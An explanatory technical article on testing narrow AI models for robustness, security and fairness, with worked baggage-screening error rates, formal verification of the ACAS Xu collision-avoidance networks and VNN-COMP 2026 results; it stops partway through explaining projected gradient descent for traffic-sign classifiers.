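# Testing Narrow AI Models for Robustness, Security and Fairness

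## Testing a narrow model against its specification

A narrow AI model is trained to do one task, or a small set of related tasks, in a defined domain. One such model compares two photographs and scores how likely they are to show the same face. Another reads a hospital patient's vital signs and raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others sort spam from ordinary mail or recognise traffic signs. Since developers and buyers know the task before the model exists, they can write a specification that states what the model must do, on which inputs, and how well. Most testing of narrow models consists of comparing a model with its specification and working out the possible consequences of any gaps between them.

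Computer scientists, software engineers and regulators all do this kind of testing but use the same words for different things. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, proposed a common vocabulary. In their scheme, quality evaluation checks the model's own properties against its specification. The properties they name are robustness (how well performance holds when inputs are noisy, unusual, shifted or deliberately altered), security (resistance to attempts to fool, corrupt, copy or extract data from the model) and fairness (the absence of unjustified differences in errors or outcomes between groups or individuals, by a stated measure). Risk evaluation starts from a shortfall in one of these properties and assesses what harm it could cause, and how likely and severe that harm is.

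Xia and Zhu treat accuracy, meaning whether the model does its basic job, as separate from robustness, security and fairness. In practice they overlap, because testers mostly measure the other three by how accuracy changes when the inputs get worse or someone attacks the model, and by how it differs between groups.

The framework also separates the model from the system around it. Xia and Zhu give the example of a car that parks itself. Its object-recognition model may pass every test and the car may still hit something, because safe parking also requires precise manoeuvring and obstacle avoidance. Conversely, a mediocre model may do little damage if a competent person checks each of its outputs. Quality evaluation can cover the model alone, but risk evaluation usually has to include the surrounding system, because the harm happens after the model produces its output.

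Verification confirms that a model or system meets its stated requirements, while validation confirms that it serves the use its users intend, and so also checks the requirements themselves. If an airport requires a model to flag 90% of the knives in X-ray images of cabin bags, a model that does so in testing passes verification. It may still fail validation if every knife in the test was steel and some passengers carry ceramic ones. Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" differently, to mean scoring a model on held-back examples while they tune it, so a developer who reports high "validation accuracy" may not have checked whether the model suits its intended use.

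### Forms a specification can take

The baggage model is imaginary, but it can carry all the common forms of requirement.

| Form | Example for the baggage model | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical property | On a stored set of images, no change of up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel alters the model's answer | A proof, or a single counterexample |
| Minimum score | The model flags at least 90% of bags that hold a prohibited item | A count on a labelled test set |
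| Limit on group differences | False alarm rates for any two groups of passengers differ by at most two percentage points | The same count, split by group |
| List of operating conditions | Two named scanner types, a maximum bag size, a maximum belt speed | Tests under each condition, and checks in use that no others occur |

In symbols, the logical property requires f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, where x is a stored image, x′ an altered copy, f the model and ε the permitted change. Too many altered copies meet this condition for any practical amount of sampling to confirm the property. Confirming it requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. A minimum score is much less strict, since the model can fail on any individual input as long as it fails on few overall. The other requirements apply only under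 the stated operating conditions, so a 90% score on images from one type of scanner is evidence only of how the model performs with that type.

The form should be more demanding when the stakes are higher. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into traditions. Benchmarking, which typically reports average scores on a fixed set of tasks, accounted for 57% of the sample. The engineering tradition of test, evaluation, verification and validation, which looks at worst cases and tries to bound them, accounted for about 8%. These shares are rough because the papers were picked for variety. According to the survey, a company building an autonomous vehicle would want the engineering approach, while someone deploying a classifier for pet photographs could reasonably rely on the average.

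The content of a specification also depends on what the model is used for. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an audit catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, contrasts a model that analyses job applications with one that inspects car bodies for defects. The first clearly needs a limit on how much results can differ between groups of people, but such a limit has no obvious meaning for the second.

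Engineers can use ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard that extends an older family of software-quality standards to AI systems, as a checklist. ISO (2023) published the first edition, which is still current, in June of that year. It adds robustness to the qualities that a requirement can address, along with transparency, the ability to adapt to a changing environment, and two kinds of human control over a running system. It also amends the definition of "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results. ISO (2022) explained in a draft of the edition that learned models are expected to have a certain error rate, so correctness and incorrectness need careful measurement. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European text of a draft second edition, adds environmental sustainability and a separate quality model for AI services. National bodies voted on that draft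 until March 2026, and arc42's reference page *ISO/IEC 25059* lists the new edition as a final draft.

The standard supplies only headings, and *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) points out that a company still has to choose concrete metrics and thresholds before it can apply them. The standard also classifies fairness differently from Xia and Zhu. They count it among the properties of a model, while the standard puts it under "societal and ethical risk mitigation", a quality of the system in use. Both classifications have some merit, because a tester can measure a gap in error rates on the model alone, but whether the gap is unjustified depends on what people do with the output.

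### Why learned models rarely have a complete specification

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. For a learned model, developers instead collect examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. To train a model to detect knives in X-rays, for example, developers use labelled images in place of a written rule describing how a knife looks from every angle, under a laptop or half hidden by a belt buckle. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) lists the lack of requirements and design specifications among the characteristics of machine-learning models, along with their lack of robustness.

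The usual test has this gap too. Developers set aside a random part of their examples, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. A good score supports a claim about average performance on future data from the same source, but doesn't show how the model will behave on other data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same score on held-out data. Which of these models the procedure returns depends on choices that nobody regards as important, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary starting point of training.

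For example, in a small epidemic model, early infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.45 with four both give growth of 0.2 a day, so the two epidemics can't be distinguished from early case counts. Yet in the standard equations, the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 12%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early simulated data and found that the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on where the fitting procedure started.

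The same thing happens with large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, identical except for the random seed. On the ordinary test the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. Ordinary accuracy did little to predict which copies would do better on corrupted images, since the correlations were weak and statistically compatible with zero. A bigger classifier, first trained on a much larger set of images, did far better on the pixelated pictures (55.5%), but its copies also varied several times more there than on the ordinary test.

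In a medical example that is closer to a product, they trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point, this time in the last stage of training. They then tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more there than on the standard test. Two copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities clearly differed on the fifth. The new camera's test set had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the extra variation was larger than the sample size would easily explain.

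Fairness can also vary by chance among models that perform about equally well on their task. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 language models that score how similar two sentences are, measuring how closely each model's association of professions with men or women correlated with US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' scores on the task itself stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

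Underspecification differs from misleading training data, which D'Amour and colleagues illustrate with a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. When training data are misleading, a model does well in training by learning the wrong rule, and retraining on the same data should produce the same defect. With underspecification, both good and bad rules fit the data, and a developer may get a good one by luck. A test result therefore applies only to the particular trained model. A vendor who retrains with the same code and data has a new model to test.

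As a remedy, D'Amour and colleagues propose stating the required behaviour explicitly and testing for it with what they call stress tests. A tester can score the model separately for each subgroup, score it on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, or change one detail of a single input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Each test in effect adds a requirement to the specification, but only one that somebody thought of.

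### Error rates in a worked example

Suppose the baggage model screens 10,000 bags, and 100 of them contain a prohibited item. The base rate, the share of bags that actually contain one, is 1%. The model gives each bag a score and flags those that score above a threshold set by the operator.

At the chosen threshold, the model flags 90 of the 100 positive bags, so its sensitivity is 90% and its false negative rate, the share of positive bags it misses, is 10%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags, a false positive rate of 5%. Of its 585 flags, 90 are correct, so its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is about 15%.

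People tend to find that number surprising in a model with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, but it follows from the base rate. With base rate p, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the positive predictive value is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). If 1,000 of the 10,000 bags held a prohibited item, the same model would find 900 and wrongly flag 450, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A vendor's figure from a test set in which half the bags are positive can badly mislead a buyer about how many flags will be correct, even if the vendor reports every count honestly.

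Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The model classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 bags correctly, about 95%, but a model that never flagged anything would get 99%.

With a higher threshold, the model raises fewer false alarms but misses more prohibited items. It might find 75 of the 100 positive bags, miss the other 25, and wrongly flag only 99 harmless bags, so 43% of its flags would be correct. To compare models without fixing a threshold, testers often use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. With 100 positive and 9,900 negative bags there are 990,000 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.95 ranks 940,500 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it does not change with the base rate, and testers cannot work out from it alone how many false alarms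 a given airport will get.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 20% probability to each of 500 bags, about 100 of them should be positive. Halving every probability doesn't change the ranking or the AUC, but it makes calibrated probabilities too low by a factor of two. Calibration matters whenever somebody uses the model's output as a probability, for instance to decide whether a search is worth the delay.

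All of these are estimates from a sample. If the specification requires 90% sensitivity and the model finds 90 of 100 positive bags, it passes, but the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* criticises an earlier method for comparing a success rate with a threshold without accounting for this variability. Narrowing the interval to about two points either way takes 1,000 positive bags, which means scanning 100,000 bags if 1% are positive.

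### The same example under blur, attack and unequal treatment

Each of the attributes shows up as a different disturbance of these counts.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 10,000 bags | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Blurred images | 70 | 30 | 495 | 12% |
| Attacker hides five bags | 85 | 15 | 495 | 15% |
| Group A, 5,000 of the original bags | 45 | 5 | 165 | 21% |
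| Group B, the other 5,000 | 45 | 5 | 330 | 12% |

In one example of a robustness failure, a worn part in the scanner blurs the images, sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, and misses rise from 10 to 30. The false positive rate happens to stay at 5%, so the staff see 565 flags instead of 585 and can't tell from their daily work that misses have tripled. A tester can find this problem beforehand by deliberately blurring the test images, but only if blur is on the list of conditions to try.

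In the security case, an attacker picks five bags that the model would have flagged and repacks them until it no longer flags them. Sensitivity across all bags falls only from 90% to 85%, but for the attacker's bags it is zero. Average performance on ordinary passengers' bags is therefore a poor measure of security, and *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross et al., 2025) accordingly lists performance on inputs designed to cause failure as a property separate from general robustness. A security test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. The figure of five bags is a guess at what someone with limited access to the scanner could manage. An attacker with a private copy of the model could practise on it and get many more bags through.

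The fairness rows split the original 10,000 bags between two groups of passengers, with 50 positive bags in each. Sensitivity is 90% for both groups. The false positive rate is 3.3% for group A and 6.7% for group B, so passengers in group B with harmless bags are twice as likely to be searched. The overall counts are the same as in the first row, so the gap is visible only when the results are split by group. Whoever writes the specification also has to choose which difference to limit, because common fairness criteria can conflict. Some laws now require companies to run tests like these.

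### From errors to harm

None of the above establishes how serious these problems are. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that risk depends on the model and its context of use together, so an informative evaluation has to consider the path from the model's output to the harm. They write about general-purpose models, but the point also applies to narrow ones.

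The same measured unfairness in a model can cause different harm at two airports, depending on what follows a flag. If a flag leads to a five-minute search by hand, the 495 wrong flags take up about 41 hours of staff time and cause some annoyance. If police instead question each flagged passenger and keep a record, the wrong flags produce 495 police records on people who did nothing, 330 of them in group B.

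The same applies to misses. Suppose a human operator also looks at every image and catches 80% of what the model misses, so ten misses become two. On the blurred images, the model misses 30 items. The operator is looking at the same blurred images and might catch only half of those, so 15 would get through instead of the six expected at the 80% rate. A safeguard that fails for the same reason as the model catches fewer of its misses than the safeguard's separate test score suggests.

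Some misses are also more serious than others. The ten bags missed in the original test might hold mostly forgotten scissors and bottles of water. The attacker's five bags hold whatever the attacker wanted on the aircraft, so they could easily matter more than all the accidental misses combined.

The threshold should depend on these consequences. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the operator should flag a bag when its probability exceeds c / (c + m), where c is the harm from a wrong flag and m the harm from a miss. If a flag leads only to a quick hand search, a miss might be 99 times as harmful as a wrong flag, which makes the right threshold 1%. If every flag brings the police, a wrong flag does more harm, and a miss might be only nine times as harmful. The same model, with the same measured properties, should then flag only bags above 10%.

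## ACAS Xu: proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it compares the position, heading and speed of its own aircraft (the ownship) with those of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. In one research prototype, small neural networks choose the advisory, and these networks have been a standard test case for formal verification since 2017. They are close to the best case for proof because they are small, they have few inputs, and engineers can state exactly what at least some of the right answers are.

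The original design has no learned model. Its developers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a large table (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). The table takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft electronics (*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020). Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce its scores, and together these take up less than three megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring the neural network version in 2018. The networks that researchers analyse are early prototypes, so a fault in them is not evidence of a fault in any certified product.

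ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to it, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

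Developers had previously tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks. A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives an answer for every point between them, and it could be wrong at points the simulations didn't test.

### The written properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. Three are below, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

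| In words | Input constraints | Output constraint |
|---|---|---|
| φ3: if the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the ownship, the network does not advise clear of conflict | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder speed ≥ 960 | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score |
| φ5: if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, ψ within 0.005 of −π, own speed 100 to 400, intruder speed 0 to 400 | Strong right has the lowest score |
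| φ8: with a large vertical separation and a previous weak left, the network advises weak left again or clear of conflict | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, both speeds 600 to 1200 | Weak left or clear of conflict has the lowest score |

Each property covers every input in a given box, so settling it takes either a proof or a single counterexample. A verifier is a program that searches the box for an input whose scores break the output constraint. It either finds one, which anyone can confirm by running the network, or proves that none exists.

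### Case-splitting and Reluplex

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum, z, of the values from the previous layer and outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. In either state the unit is a linear function, and computers are very good at solving systems of linear constraints, but the verifier can't determine in advance which state each unit will be in.

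Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. If only the first unit is active, y = x, and if only the second is active, y = −x. Both are at most 1. If both units are active or both are inactive, x must be 0, so y = 0. Since y stays below 1.5 in all four cases, the property holds.

Two units give four combinations, but 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these are impossible or irrelevant, but a verifier still has to rule them out. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

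Their solver, Reluplex, delays the splitting as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints by repeatedly adjusting variables that are out of bounds. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the two not to match. It first repairs variables that are out of bounds, then mismatched ReLUs, which may push other variables out of bounds again. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

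The solver also derives tighter limits on each variable as it runs. If these limits mean that a unit's input must be positive, the unit is active and the solver doesn't need to split it. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to determine whether each of the others was active.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple test queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, two other solvers solved two each, and another two solved none.

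The real properties took much longer. Katz and colleagues tested each one on the networks it was meant for, a total of 171 combinations of property and network. By their counts, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. It took just under eight hours altogether to prove φ3 on all 42 relevant networks, and just over five hours to prove φ5 on its single network. Another property, that one network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, took 50 hours.

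One of the 36 counterexamples concerns φ8. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 concern φ2, which says that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues later decided that these violations were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn for a while after it stops being necessary. In 35 of the 36 cases, then, the proof attempt exposed a badly chosen requirement, which is a failure of validation.

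### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of the best current verifiers instead start by calculating limits on what the network can output, and split the problem only where those limits are too loose.

The simplest version uses intervals. In the two-unit example, x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two intervals gives a y between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. The calculation doesn't account for both units depending on the same x, so it allows both to be 1 at once, which can't happen.

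We now split the input at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second is exactly 0, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is exactly 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem, stops if they prove the property, and otherwise splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each part. It can split on an input, as here, or on whether a particular ReLU is active. If a part contains a real violation, splitting cannot prove the property, so verifiers also search for counterexamples.

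A verifier needs fewer splits when its bounds are tighter. It can replace the interval for a unit with a linear formula in x that is never below the unit's output. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the verifier can prove the property without splitting. In a network with hundreds of units, the formulas are looser and the verifier usually still has to split, but each step is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly.

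### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Its ACAS Xu benchmark tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some instances never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per instance.

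| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved, out of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 |

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, mostly needed less than three seconds. Some of the gain since 2017 comes from hardware, because the three leading tools all ran on cloud machines with graphics processors. But splitting also seems to matter a lot. SuperSimple (last row), a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled only half of the instances.

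Vibecheck, which came second overall, is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Not all of the 47 refutations indicate dangerous faults. Most of them must concern φ2, because Katz and colleagues had already refuted that property on 35 networks and accepted the result.

ACAS Xu is therefore more or less a solved benchmark, but it's a small one. Its networks have about 13,000 parameters each and five inputs. Results on larger networks were mixed:

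- On two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 instances.
- On a classifier with 3.6 million parameters and larger images, the best tool settled 178 of 200.
- On 60 instances that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty, from networks trained specifically to be easier to verify, the best tool settled 38.
- On a classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties.

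The last result shows that the difficulty of a proof doesn't depend only on the size of the network. Some of those 18 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, so the box of inputs is small even though the network is huge. However, no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks in the competition.

The tool ACT's results on vision transformers, a type of image model with more complicated internal operations, deserve some suspicion. ACT reported a proof for all 200 instances from two small vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. No other tool produced a counterexample to any of these proofs, but the benchmark's creators had removed the images for which they could find one, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose false proofs. ACT received penalties for wrong answers on other benchmarks, including three on ACAS Xu.

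### Counterexamples, rounding and false proofs

The competition has no answer key for most instances. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because one tool could prove the exact property while another found an input that violated only the loosened version.

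The organisers tightened the rule for 2026, and the input must now satisfy the original constraints exactly. They run the network on it with fixed software and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample stands and counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that claimed a proof.

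They need this middle category because computers round numbers. Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Even the order of additions can change the last digits. A proof about the real-number network can therefore be false for the program that runs.

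Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee in practice. They tested small image classifiers with a verifier that should, in theory, always return the right answer. They reduced each image's brightness until the verifier only just certified the classification as robust. They then found the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the network's answer, and adjusted its pixels by up to two ten-millionths until rounding error changed the answer. They tried this on 64 images with five software routines for running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted alteration that changed the answer, although the verifier had ruled this out.

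Jia and Rinard searched for these images deliberately, so the share is weak evidence of how often a proof fails by accident. The problem matters most where an attacker can choose the exact digits of the input, and nobody can control an intruder aircraft's position to seven decimal places. Still, a proof is supposed to cover every input, and Reluplex had this weakness from the start. It used floating-point arithmetic for speed, checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and reset its equations if the error was too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results without guaranteeing them. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had since observed occasional incorrect results from Reluplex.

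Jia and Rinard reject the simple fix of proving robustness for slightly larger alterations than necessary and hoping that the margin absorbs the rounding error. Their reason is that the error has no guaranteed limit unless someone calculates one. A sound verifier has to round its own bounds outwards at every step and also allow for rounding in the deployed network, which ties the proof to particular software and hardware. Another option is to restrict the network to coarse values so that rounding errors can't build up.

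### From single advisories to whole encounters

Suppose that all of this works, and that an engineer has an airtight proof of φ3. How much safer is the aircraft?

Properties φ3 and φ5 guarantee less than they seem to. φ3 applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, when the aircraft are approaching each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. Aviation engineers count it as a near mid-air collision when two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other. At 1,940 feet per second, aircraft that start 1,800 feet apart are that close in about two-thirds of a second. A strong turn changes the ownship's heading by two degrees in that time, so if the aircraft are already at the same altitude, the near collision will happen whatever the network advises. φ5 covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, where the near collision has already happened.

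φ3 also says nothing about which way to turn, and its box is tiny. Multiplying its share of each input's range gives about one forty-millionth of all possible inputs. Volume is a crude measure, as encounters are not spread evenly, but the property plainly leaves most situations alone.

The more basic limitation is that these properties concern one advisory at a time. During an encounter, the network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and a second later the network issues another advisory, perhaps in the opposite direction. Each advisory can satisfy every written property and the aircraft can still collide. To rule that out, a verifier has to analyse the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, which is called the closed loop.

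Bak and Tran checked whether an encounter could begin safely and end in a near collision. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys instantly and turns ideally, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They then rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, for example to the nearest 1.5 degrees of heading, so that there were finitely many cases to run. Starting from every near-collision state, they worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the later one. If a chain of these states reached back to a point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), they had found such an encounter.

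The first attempt at a proof split the near-collision states into about 1.27 million pieces. It usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks without rounding the inputs, the aircraft still came too close.

In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the near collision still happens. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a second, more worrying case, the intruder is coming up from behind and the ownship is already moving clear of its path, but the system turns the ownship back into the intruder's way. Without ACAS Xu there would have been no near collision. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds and goes wrong near the end, when the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. At that moment the angle to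 the intruder jumps from −π to π. These values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this a strong candidate for the cause.

Such encounters are rare among random ones. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same ideal assumptions, drawing the starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 simulations. With the aircraft converging in altitude as well, most batches contained none. These rates don't carry over to real traffic, where pilots manoeuvre and speeds are not uniformly distributed. With a low rate, the system could still be a net benefit. Developers usually judge collision avoidance by comparing the number of near collisions with and without it, but a system that prevents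 many can still cause a few, which can't be identified from this comparison.

Bak and Tran also used the method to prove, in 32 minutes, that the version with rounded inputs is safe under their assumptions when the ownship flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof doesn't extend to the original networks, and it covers speeds of around 700 miles an hour, which few drones reach. When they lowered the range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision again. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had earlier verified closed-loop safety for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

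Bak and Tran think rounding the inputs could be a practical route to certification. The network then behaves like a very large table, so a verifier only has to run it, whatever its size or type. This also avoids having to reason about a version of the network that uses real-number arithmetic, which is never run in practice. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly.

### Aviation guidance for learned components

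The aviation industry has some interest in these methods. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace proposed it because certification authorities will expect high-assurance methods for safety-critical products that use machine learning. Seven tools solved all of the benchmark's 62 instances in 2026.

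Those authorities are still working out what they will accept. They approve conventional aviation software partly because engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for a network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) offered an alternative, "learning assurance", in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, dated March 2024. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data represent them, and verifies the trained model. The developer then has to verify the version that runs on the aircraft, and differences in rounding would matter at this step.

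That guidance covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. A drone that followed ACAS Xu advisories without a human decision would probably fall under the guidance for more autonomous systems, which EASA left for later. In November 2025, the agency invited public comment on a first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have worked on a joint process standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain machine learning. The standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) was still a draft in late 2025. Such a standard can require developers to state and verify requirements, but they still have to come up with the right ones. For ACAS Xu, these would have to include a requirement on the distance between the two aircraft over a whole encounter.

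## Traffic-sign classifiers: measuring robustness to altered images

To test a traffic-sign classifier, testers take a photograph with a known label, choose a set of changes that shouldn't matter, and require the model to give the right answer under all of them. This requirement is weaker than the one used for ACAS Xu, because engineers could describe a dangerous encounter between two aircraft in feet and radians, but nobody can describe a stop sign or a knife in an X-ray that way.

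This measurement only covers images close to the test photographs, so a model can pass on every photograph and still fail on a kind of sign that the test set doesn't include.

### Robust accuracy under a bounded change

The most common set of permitted changes is the one in the baggage model's brightness requirement. A colour image consists of three numbers for each pixel, and each number can change by at most ε. Researchers call the resulting set of images the epsilon-ball around the original image, although with this measure of distance it is a box. The model is robust on an image x with the correct label y if it assigns the label y to x + δ for every permitted change δ.

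Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every alteration up to size ε. Ordinary accuracy, usually called clean accuracy, is the case ε = 0, so robust accuracy can't be higher. An altered image that the model misclassifies is called an adversarial example.

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with ε = 8/255. Computers usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph can change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. A person would barely notice these changes, but each number can take up to 17 values, so one photograph has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered copies.

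Random sampling from these copies is a very weak test. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "truck" if the total is positive. If an attacker moves every number by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.017, 55 times less. The model could therefore classify millions of noisy copies correctly and still misclassify the one an attacker would choose.

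### Projected gradient descent

A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one for very small changes. The weights are then its gradient, which anyone with a copy of the network can calculate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient to search for the worst altered copy. The tester chooses a loss L, a number that grows as the model moves away from the correct label, and repeats the update

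δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).

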